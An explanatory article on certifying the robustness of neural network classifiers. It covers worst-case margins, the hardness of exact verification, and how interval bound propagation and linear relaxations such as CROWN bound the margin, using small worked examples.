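# Why a robust classifier can be hard to certify: exact worst-case margins and fast bounds

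## What is the exact worst-case margin, and why is it hard to compute?

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from an input, such as an image, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is called on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative.

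An attacker can often change the prediction of an ordinarily trained classifier by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that no adversarial example exists within a perturbation region around a given input. This region is usually the set of images whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small number ε. If the prediction stays correct throughout the region, the classifier is locally robust at that input.

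These regions contain too many images to test one by one. An image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the region is a box in 784 dimensions. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel would have at least 26 permitted values even if it could take only the 256 levels that an image file stores. The box would then hold more than 10^1,100 images.

### The margin and its minimum

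The margin at an image is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores a picture of an eight at 4.1 for "eight", 2.6 for "two" and lower for everything else, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

The exact worst-case margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation region. Write f_i(x′) for the score of class i at image x′, y for the correct class and B for the region. Then

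exact worst-case margin = min over x′ in B of [ f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x′) ].

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) formulates local robustness this way and notes that only the sign of the minimum matters. If the minimum is positive, the correct class wins at every image in the region; if it is zero or negative, a rival class ties or wins at one or more images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) instead maximise the rival's score minus the correct one. Negating an upper bound in their notation gives a lower bound on the margin defined above.

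### Refuted, proved or inconclusive

Since the exact value is hard to get, researchers usually trap it between two numbers that are easier to compute:

certified lower bound ≤ exact worst-case margin ≤ lowest margin an attack has found.

The right-hand number comes from searching the region for an image with a low margin. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the region, estimates which small change to the pixels would lower the margin most, and makes that change. It then moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. PGD repeats these steps many times, often from several random starting points. The final image lies in the region, so its margin cannot be below the minimum.

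The left-hand number is a lower bound from a verifier, typically one that passes bounds through the layers and allows for more outputs than the network can produce. The bound's usefulness depends on the verifier being sound, which means it never reports a lower bound above the true minimum and so never "proves" a false property. The relaxation gap is the difference between the bound and the true minimum.

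Some invented numbers show what can happen.

| Lowest margin found by attack | Certified lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.9 | Refuted: the attack's image is a counterexample |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Proved: every image in the region has a margin of at least 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | Inconclusive: the exact value lies somewhere from −0.4 to 0.8 |

The lower bound of −0.4 in the last row is inconclusive. Some image may have a negative margin, or the bound may be loose and the true worst-case margin well above zero. Maleki and Adibi call a robust input that a verifier fails to prove a "false negative" and describe it as verified non-robust, which is misleading because the verifier has not shown that the input is non-robust. They are right, though, that loose bounds can leave robust inputs unproved but never certify an input that is not robust.

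Likewise, for a whole test set, the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound on the true robust share, and the share that survives attack is an upper bound. In one MNIST example, Maleki and Adibi put the upper bound at 48%. A fast verifier based on linear constraints proved 14% of the inputs robust. Another, which needed more computation and often failed to converge, proved 22%. Running the fast verifier first and the slower one on the remaining inputs proved 36%. The results can be combined because a proof from any one sound verifier is enough. All these figures are for the same network, so a certified share of 14% or 22% reflects the verifier as much as the classifier.

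Unlike an incomplete verifier, which may stop without an answer, a complete verifier always settles the question given enough time, generally by splitting the problem into cases. Gowal and colleagues limited an exact solver to ten minutes per image. When time ran out, they used a looser method, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. Their published error rates may therefore overstate the true rates.

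The field's annual competition reflects these distinctions in its scoring. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has the burden of proof, since it can settle the matter by producing the image. But computers round numbers, so an image whose margin is almost zero may be a counterexample when one program runs the network and not when another does. The 2026 organisers therefore fixed one reference environment. A counterexample that passed only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs kept its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's proof.

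### Why an attack cannot replace a proof

A long attack can fail even when an adversarial image exists, as Gowal and colleagues showed with a small convolutional network and an MNIST "eight". They set ε = 0.1 and ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same region then found an image that the network classified as a "two". The exact worst-case margin was therefore negative, although PGD had found only positive margins.

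PGD can miss the true minimum margin because it is a local method. It follows the slope downwards from its current point, so it can get stuck where the margin slopes upwards in every direction, even far from the true minimum. More steps and restarts lower this risk, but no number of them guarantees that the smallest margin PGD finds is the true minimum.

The competition's SoundnessBench benchmark tests whether tools mistake a failed search for a proof. Its designers planted counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them, so a tool that makes this mistake can be caught reporting a false property as proved. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, works roughly this way. It samples the region, refines the most promising points and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its own description calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, meaning that they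 may often be right but are not certificates.

### Where the difficulty comes from

A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Suppose we fix whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. An "on" neuron's input must be at least zero, and its output equals its input. An "off" neuron's input must be at most zero, and its output is zero. These conditions are all linear, and under them the gap between the correct score and any one rival's score is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the minimum gap is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Solving one for every rival class and every on/off pattern, and keeping the smallest result, gives the exact worst-case margin.

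The number of possible patterns makes the exact margin hard to compute. Bounds on a neuron's input often show that it stays on or stays off throughout the region, so it adds no cases. A neuron whose computed bounds include both negative and positive values is called unstable, and each unstable neuron doubles the number of patterns. Ten unstable neurons allow 1,024 patterns, thirty allow more than a billion, and a hundred allow about 10^30. The smallest of the three architectures that Gowal and colleagues trained has about 8,300 hidden neurons on colour images. Many of those neurons will be stable, many patterns will match no image in the region, and good verifiers discard large groups of cases at once. But no known method is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth in the number of cases on every network.

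Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which is a formal reason to doubt that an efficient method exists. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues published this result for ReLU networks in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

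One gap concerned how to check a "yes" answer efficiently. A counterexample would prove the answer, but its coordinates are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no argument that they always have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons. Given the right pattern, a single linear program confirms that a counterexample exists. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the undecided neurons and not from the number of pixels.

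Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends this result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

### A logic formula as a network

To show that a problem is this hard, one can rewrite a known hard problem as an instance of it. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false values to variables makes every clause in a logical formula true, where each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, is built this way. Edoardo Manino created it by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables and turning each into a network with one hidden layer. Because he knew the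 correct answers beforehand, the benchmark also exposes bugs in verifiers.

A formula adapted from Sälzer and Lange shows how such an encoding can work:

(X0 or X1) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes one neuron:

- ReLU(1 − x0 − x1)
- ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)
- ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, each clause neuron outputs 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. An assignment satisfies the formula when the sum of these outputs, V, is 0.

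The network needs a penalty for fractional inputs, because setting every input to ½ makes all three neurons output 0 without giving a true-or-false assignment. With two more neurons per variable, the network can compute ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The sum of these distances, D, is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. This step was another weak point in the 2017 proof, whose gadget allowed some fractional values. With c clauses and v variables, the network has c + 2v hidden neurons, the same number as in Manino's benchmark.

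To get a margin, we set the correct class's score to ½ and the only rival's score to 1 − V − D, so the margin is V + D − ½. The perturbation region is the box from 0 to 1, centred on the input where every coordinate is ½. There, V = 0 and D = 2, so the margin is 1.5. At the corner (1, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies the formula, the margin is −½.

If the formula were unsatisfiable, the margin would be at least ½ everywhere. Every input would lie nearest to a corner where some clause is false. That clause's neuron can drop below 1 by at most the amount the inputs have moved away from the corner, while D rises by at least that amount. We can therefore tell from the sign of the exact worst-case margin whether the formula has a solution, so any method that always computes that sign quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

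The example also shows how an attack gets stuck. At (0, 0, 0, 0), one clause is false and the margin is ½. No small step from there lowers the margin, so PGD can stop at that corner even though the counterexample is at an adjacent corner of the box.

None of this proves that exact verification must take exponential time. Maleki and Adibi write that the worst-case running time of complete methods grows exponentially with network size, which fairly describes existing methods. Researchers used to extend the claim to every possible method by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(εn) for some fixed ε > 0 (a different ε from the pixel limit). OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows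 slightly more slowly than n.

An older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is still plausible. An equivalent form is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0. Brunner and colleagues also give a rule for carrying such limits over to other problems. The network above grows only in proportion to its formula, so if the hypothesis is true, deciding the sign of the margin takes nearly exponential time in the worst case. Specifically, no algorithm could do it for every network with k ReLU neurons in time 2^O(k^(1−δ)), even with an extra factor polynomial in the network's size.

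The refutation does not provide a faster verifier either. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, stresses that the algorithm covers 3-SAT and its close relatives, not NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can increase the number of variables too much. When Fortnow returned to the question in December, it was still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Even for 3-SAT, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design offer no advantage on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, while the largest formulas in the SAT ReLU benchmark have 100.

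## How does a single bound-propagation pass work, and where does it lose precision?

Because an exact answer can take so long, verifiers usually begin with a bound-propagation pass. The pass works through the layers once to turn each pixel's permitted range into a certified lower bound on the margin, and it takes a predictable amount of time on any network. Its precision depends on how much it records about each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lowest and a highest value. A linear relaxation keeps two linear functions of the neuron's input, one below its output and one above, which takes more computation but usually gives a tighter bound.

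### Interval bound propagation

Take one layer whose incoming values a₁, a₂, … each lie in a known interval. Write μ for the list of midpoints and r for the list of radii, where a radius is half an interval's width. The layer multiplies the incoming values by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, so neuron i receives

z_i = b_i + W_i1 a₁ + W_i2 a₂ + …

The incoming value a_j can stray from its midpoint by at most r_j, which moves z_i by at most |W_ij| r_j. These movements all push z_i upwards when every value with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every value with a negative weight is at the bottom. The opposite choice pushes z_i down by the same amount. The results therefore lie in intervals with

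centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed.

Suppose a₁ lies between 1 and 3, a₂ lies between 0 and 2, and z = 2a₁ − a₂ − 4. The midpoints of a₁ and a₂ are 2 and 1, and both radii are 1. The centre of z is 4 − 1 − 4 = −1 and its radius is 2 + 1 = 3, so z lies between −4 and 2. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the output bounds, 0 and 2. The neuron is unstable because its input bounds, −4 and 2, have opposite signs.

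The pass repeats these two steps until it reaches the scores. Subtracting the rival's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest then gives a lower bound on the margin. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction into the last layer. Suppose a hidden neuron's output a lies between 0 and 1, the correct score is 2a + 0.1 and the rival's score is a. Bounded separately, the correct score is at least 0.1 and the rival's is at most 1, so the margin is at least −0.9. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of a + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.

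IBP does two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Each neuron's interval is as narrow as the previous layer's intervals allow. IBP loses precision because its bounds cover every combination of values within those intervals, including combinations that no input can produce.

### A robust network that IBP cannot certify

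A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the hidden neurons output p = ReLU(x + 0.5) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). The margin is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.1 + p − q.

When x is below −0.5, both neurons are off and the margin is 0.1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, p rises while q stays at zero, and the margin climbs to 1.1. Above 0.5, p and q rise together and the margin stays at 1.1. The exact worst-case margin is therefore 0.1, so the classifier is robust over the whole range.

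IBP bounds x + 0.5 between −0.5 and 1.5, so p lies between 0 and 1.5. It bounds x − 0.5 between −1.5 and 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4. The relaxation gap is 0.5, and the outcome is inconclusive.

No input x gives a margin of −0.4. That would require p = 0 and q = 0.5 at the same time, but p is zero only when x is at most −0.5, and q reaches 0.5 only when x = 1. Both neurons depend on x, but their separate intervals don't capture that shared dependence.

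*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with two inputs. Expressed as a margin, the exact minimum is 0.3 and the IBP bound is −0.6. After the first linear layer and its ReLUs, even the smallest box around the reachable values contains points that no input reaches, and the next layer carries those points forward.

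The same loss occurs without any ReLUs. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the two expressions separately and adding the bounds gives a range of −5 to 9. Adding the expressions first cancels x and y and leaves 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3.

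### Enclosing a neuron between two lines

A linear relaxation gets this benefit by keeping formulas instead of numbers for as long as it can. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, because substituting one linear formula into another gives a linear formula. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe linear relaxations as the basis of today's leading neural network verifiers and note that they are exact at linear layers and inexact only at nonlinear ones.

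At a ReLU neuron, the method first needs bounds l and u on the neuron's input z. A stable neuron's output is exactly z or exactly 0, so only an unstable neuron, with l below zero and u above it, needs an approximation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It lies above the graph in between because the graph is flat and then turns upwards. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It never rises above the ReLU because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

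The method then works backwards from the margin, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To keep the result a lower bound, we replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in that layer's inputs z. Those inputs are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so we substitute the sums and collect the terms. This is the step at which contributions of opposite sign cancel. Repeating the process down to the pixels gives

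m(x) ≥ A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + k

for every image in the region. The minimum of a linear function over a box needs no search. Each pixel with a positive coefficient goes to the bottom of its range and each pixel with a negative coefficient goes to the top. The certified lower bound is therefore the function's value at the original image minus ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

### CROWN and its default slopes

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the standard example of this method. By default, CROWN sets α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right, so the total is smallest when α is 1 or 0, depending on which side is longer.

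In the two-neuron example, p has a positive weight in the margin, so it needs a lower line. Its input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the default is α = 1 and the line is x + 0.5. The output q has a negative weight and needs an upper line, which is 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25(x + 1). Substituting both gives

m(x) ≥ 0.1 + (x + 0.5) − 0.25(x + 1) = 0.35 + 0.75x.

At x = −1 this is −0.4, the same as IBP's bound. IBP gets it by combining p = 0 with q = 0.5, which cannot occur at the same input. CROWN gets it from the single input x = −1, where its upper line for q is exact but its lower line for p gives −0.5, which a ReLU cannot output.

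CROWN can give a looser bound than IBP. If we remove q from the example, the margin is 0.1 + p. IBP gets the exact minimum of 0.1 because it uses the fact that p is at least zero. CROWN with its default slope still gets −0.4.

A steep lower line also explains why Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN improved on, does better in this example. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which for p is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The resulting bound is −0.275. Minimising the area between the lines is a rule of thumb that does not always give the best bound on the margin.

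The rule works well on average. Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove that an image would not be mistaken for one randomly chosen rival class. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, this ε averaged 0.0082 over 100 images for Fast-Lin and 0.0100 for CROWN, a 21% improvement. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the improvement was 26%. CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 16.7 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, about twice as long as Fast-Lin.

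Although CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, the ranking can reverse on networks trained to have good IBP bounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, verified such networks with both methods. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, IBP left 10.68% of the test images misclassified or unproved, and CROWN left 65.26%. With ε = 0.4, the figures were 16.76% and 99.57%.

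In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the choice of lines and prove that CROWN with suitable lines is always at least as tight as IBP. For an unstable ReLU neuron, α = 0 is enough, since both lines then stay between 0 and u, the limits that IBP would use. A verifier can also run both methods and keep the higher bound.

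### Why CROWN costs more

Most of CROWN's computation goes to finding the bounds l and u, which it needs for each hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. It finds them by treating the neuron as if it were the output and substituting backwards from there. It does this layer by layer, starting from the first, because each layer's bounds depend on those of all earlier layers.

For a network with m layers of n neurons, the time to compute linear bounds grows as m²n³, while the time for an ordinary run or for IBP grows as mn². According to the 2022 paper *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, linear bounds require a number of network runs proportional to the number of input values, while IBP requires a small fixed number.

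Memory can be the first limit on CROWN, which stores a matrix linking each pair of layers. Lyu and colleagues found that it needed more than 12 gigabytes to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. One compromise is to compute the hidden neurons' bounds with IBP and use backward substitution only for the margin. This avoids most of the computation, but the looser values of l and u give looser lines.

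### Optimised slopes and the triangle relaxation

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) search with gradient steps like those of a PGD attack, but they adjust the slopes instead of the pixels and aim to raise the bound. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. If the search stops early, the bound is less precise but still sound.

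The two-neuron example has only one slope to choose. With a general α, the lower bound becomes

m(x) ≥ 0.1 + α(x + 0.5) − 0.25(x + 1) = 0.5α − 0.15 + (α − 0.25)x.

The line's lowest value is at x = −1 when α = 1 and at x = 1 when α = 0. This value rises as α moves from either end toward 0.25, where the line is flat and the bound is −0.025.

| Method | Lower line for p | Certified lower bound | Relaxation gap |
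|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | none (p ≥ 0) | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| CROWN, default slope | x + 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.75(x + 0.5) | −0.275 | 0.375 |
| CROWN, best slope | 0.25(x + 0.5) | −0.025 | 0.125 |
| Triangle relaxation | both 0 and x + 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.125 |

The triangle relaxation in the last row avoids choosing a slope by keeping two lower lines at once. For an unstable neuron with output a, it requires

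a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers introduced this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex description of the neuron based on l and u alone can be tighter, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) explains.

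With two lower lines per neuron, simple backward substitution no longer works, because the better line can depend on the input. The verifier has to solve a linear program instead. In the example, the lowest value is at x = −0.5, where p can be 0 and q can be as high as 0.25(−0.5 + 1) = 0.125. The bound is 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, the same as CROWN's with the best slope.

Xu and colleagues, building on earlier work, explain that the two match because the slopes correspond to variables in the dual of the linear program, a companion problem with the same optimal value. If both methods use the same l and u for every neuron, the best slopes therefore give exactly the triangle bound. Gradient steps may not reach the best slopes, but on a graphics processor they are ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program. They still take several times as much computation as plain CROWN, since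 every step needs another full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out.

### Why the best single-neuron relaxation still fails

The triangle relaxation keeps track of x, so unlike IBP, it never pairs the value of p at x = −1 with the value of q at x = 1. But it still treats the two neurons separately. At x = −0.5, both neurons output 0, but the triangle allows q to be 0.125.

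The bound uses q = 0.125 at x = −0.5, which is allowed because a convex set contains every weighted average of its points. This value averages two real cases, q = 0 at x = −1 with weight ¾ and q = 0.5 at x = 1 with weight ¼. The same weights would give p = ¼ × 1.5 = 0.375 and a margin of 0.35. But the triangle for p is built separately and still allows p = 0 at x = −0.5, so the bound combines p = 0 with the averaged q and falls to −0.025.

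If we took the convex hull of all the triples (x, p, q) together, every average would have to use the same weights for both neurons. A linear function on a convex hull reaches its minimum at one of the original points, so the bound would be exactly 0.1. The remaining gap of 0.125 therefore comes entirely from relaxing the neurons one at a time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise explains that relaxing the neurons in a layer individually drops the dependencies between them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) also stress in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is optimal only for a single ReLU, not for the network as a whole.

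The problem is easy to avoid in this small case. Running IBP separately on the inputs below and above x = 0.5 would prove robustness, and so would running it on a suitable different network that computes the same function.

### How intervals grow with depth

IBP has another weakness, which appears when layers follow one another. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate it with a square that turns by 45 degrees at every layer. Let a₁ and a₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the layer compute

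(a₁ − a₂)/√2 and (a₁ + a₂)/√2.

The turned square stands on one corner and is no larger than before. IBP can only record an upright box, and the smallest one around the turned square has a radius of (1 + 1)/√2 = √2. The next layer turns this whole box, including the corners that no input reaches, so IBP needs a new box √2 times larger again. After ten layers the box has a radius of (√2)^10 = 32. The true set is then still the original square, with each coordinate running from −1 to 1, because every two turns of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself.

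Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect. A linear relaxation avoids it here, because nothing in the network is nonlinear. Substituting one layer into the next, the first output after two layers is

[(a₁ − a₂) − (a₁ + a₂)]/2 = −a₂.

The two copies of a₁ cancel and the radius is 1. IBP adds the sizes of the terms regardless of sign and gets 2.

Mao and colleagues give the general rule for networks made only of linear layers, with weight matrices W₁ to W_L. The exact output radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, and the IBP radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε. Terms of opposite sign can cancel in the exact product but not in the IBP product, because IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying.

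The box can grow even when the true set shrinks. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies this case for repeated multiplication by a single matrix. If each layer of the example also scales the square by 0.8, the true radius after ten layers is about 0.11, while the IBP radius is about 3.4.

In higher dimensions the growth can be much faster. Krukowski and colleagues analyse layers that apply random orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections. With n neurons per layer, the IBP radius grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) at each layer. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so ten layers multiply the radius by roughly a billion. The smallest box around the true set after those ten layers is only about 8 times the size of the original.

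These figures are consistent with how IBP behaves at the start of training. Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius and show that, in linear networks with random initial weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. The figures do not predict how loose IBP will be on a particular trained network, because trained networks are not sequences of random rotations.

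### What governs the gap

For a linear relaxation, all the error starts at unstable neurons. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is u|l|/(u + |l|). In a network with one hidden layer, the gap of the triangle relaxation is therefore at most the sum of

(size of the neuron's weight in the margin) × u|l|/(u + |l|)

over the unstable neurons that lower the margin. Unstable neurons that raise it add nothing, because the triangle's two lower lines follow the ReLU exactly. In the two-neuron example this limit is 0.5 × 1.5/2 = 0.375, and the actual gap is 0.125. The gap is smaller than the limit because the error for q peaks at x = 0.5, where the margin is a comfortable 1.1.

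A neuron's error grows as the bounds on its input widen, and a larger perturbation region also makes more neurons unstable. Widening the range of x in the example has both effects.

| Range of x | Exact worst-case margin | IBP, and CROWN with default slope | Best slope, and triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.058 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.025 |
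| −2 to 2 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.463 |

In the smallest range, both neurons are stable and every method is exact. IBP and default CROWN cannot prove robustness when x may move by 0.6 or more in either direction. With the best slope, the proof works up to about 0.93. The network is robust however far x moves.

The weights after the unstable neurons scale the error. If the margin were 0.1 + 10p − 10q, the exact minimum would still be 0.1, but the triangle bound would fall to 0.1 − 1.25 = −1.15. The error can also grow with the number of unstable neurons. With ten copies of the pair, each with its own input and the original weights, the exact minimum would again be 0.1 and the triangle bound −1.15. A network can therefore have a comfortable true margin and still be hard to certify if it gets that margin by subtracting large, uncertain quantities that nearly cancel.

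Depth makes this worse because errors in early layers widen the bounds in later ones. Suppose p − q feeds another ReLU neuron. Its input actually runs from 0 to 1, so the neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. CROWN with its default slopes computes a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron counts as unstable, and its upper line can be off by as much as 0.375. With the best slopes in the first layer, the computed range shrinks to −0.125 to 1.125. The neuron still counts as unstable, but the largest error falls to about 0.11.

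In deeper networks, optimising the slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation, because α-CROWN can improve the hidden neurons' bounds along with the bound on the margin, while the relaxation's linear program takes them as given. The two methods are equivalent when l and u are fixed. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the linear program initially gave a much tighter bound than CROWN with default slopes, but CROWN gave the tighter bound once the search had improved the hidden neurons' bounds. Rebuilding the linear program with those improved bounds then gave only a slightly tighter result than CROWN's.

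## Can two networks that compute the same function differ in how easily they are certified?

Yes, two networks that compute the same function can differ in how easily bound propagation certifies them. Their exact worst-case margin over a given region is the same, because it is the minimum of that function over the region. But bound propagation works from the weights, the constants and the order of operations, which can differ between the two networks. Rewriting a network can therefore turn an inconclusive bound into a proof, or the reverse, without changing any of its outputs.

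An attack such as PGD gives much the same result on both versions because it uses only the margin's value and slope at the points it visits. These match wherever the functions do, apart from rounding and points where a ReLU's input is exactly zero.

### Rewriting the two-neuron example

In the two-neuron example, the margin was 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. IBP gave a lower bound of −0.4, although the exact minimum is 0.1. A different network computes the same margin:

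m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

When x is above 0.5, the inner ReLU is off and the margin is 1.1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the inner ReLU outputs 0.5 − x, so the outer one receives x + 0.5 and the margin is x + 0.6. Below −0.5, the outer ReLU is off and the margin is 0.1. The original network gives the same margins. Both networks have two hidden neurons, but the new one has them in consecutive layers instead of in the same layer.

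IBP now computes these intervals:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 − x | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(0.5 − x) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(0.5 − x) | −0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x)) | 0 | 1 |
| m(x) | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The lower bound is exactly 0.1, so IBP proves robustness. IBP is exact here because each quantity in the new network depends on only one earlier quantity and is monotonic in it. The ends of each interval therefore come from the ends of the previous one, and each is reached by some allowed value of x, so IBP gives the network's exact range however far x may move. The original network lacks this structure because x feeds two neurons in parallel.

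The rewrite does not help every method.

| Method | Bound on the original network | Bound on the rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| CROWN, default slopes | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| CROWN, best slopes | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| Exact worst-case margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Default CROWN still fails because its rule gives the outer neuron a linear lower bound with slope 1, which allows an output of −0.5. A slope of 0 would give the exact answer. So how easy a network is to certify depends on the verifier as well as the weights.

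The rewritten network uses a clipping trick from *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals s when s is at most 1 and equals 1 when s is larger. The paper shows two ReLU networks that exactly compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For x between 0 and 1, IBP bounds one network's output between 0 and 1.5 and the other's between 0 and 1, which is the exact range.

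### Making a network harder to certify

We can just as easily make a bound worse. Suppose we add two copies of the neuron ReLU(x + 0.5) to the rewritten network, one with a weight of 10 in the margin and the other with a weight of −10. The copies always cancel, so the function stays the same. But IBP lets each copy vary separately between 0 and 1.5, so its bound drops from 0.1 to −14.9. The triangle relaxation's bound drops to −3.65. Larger weights would lower both bounds without limit.

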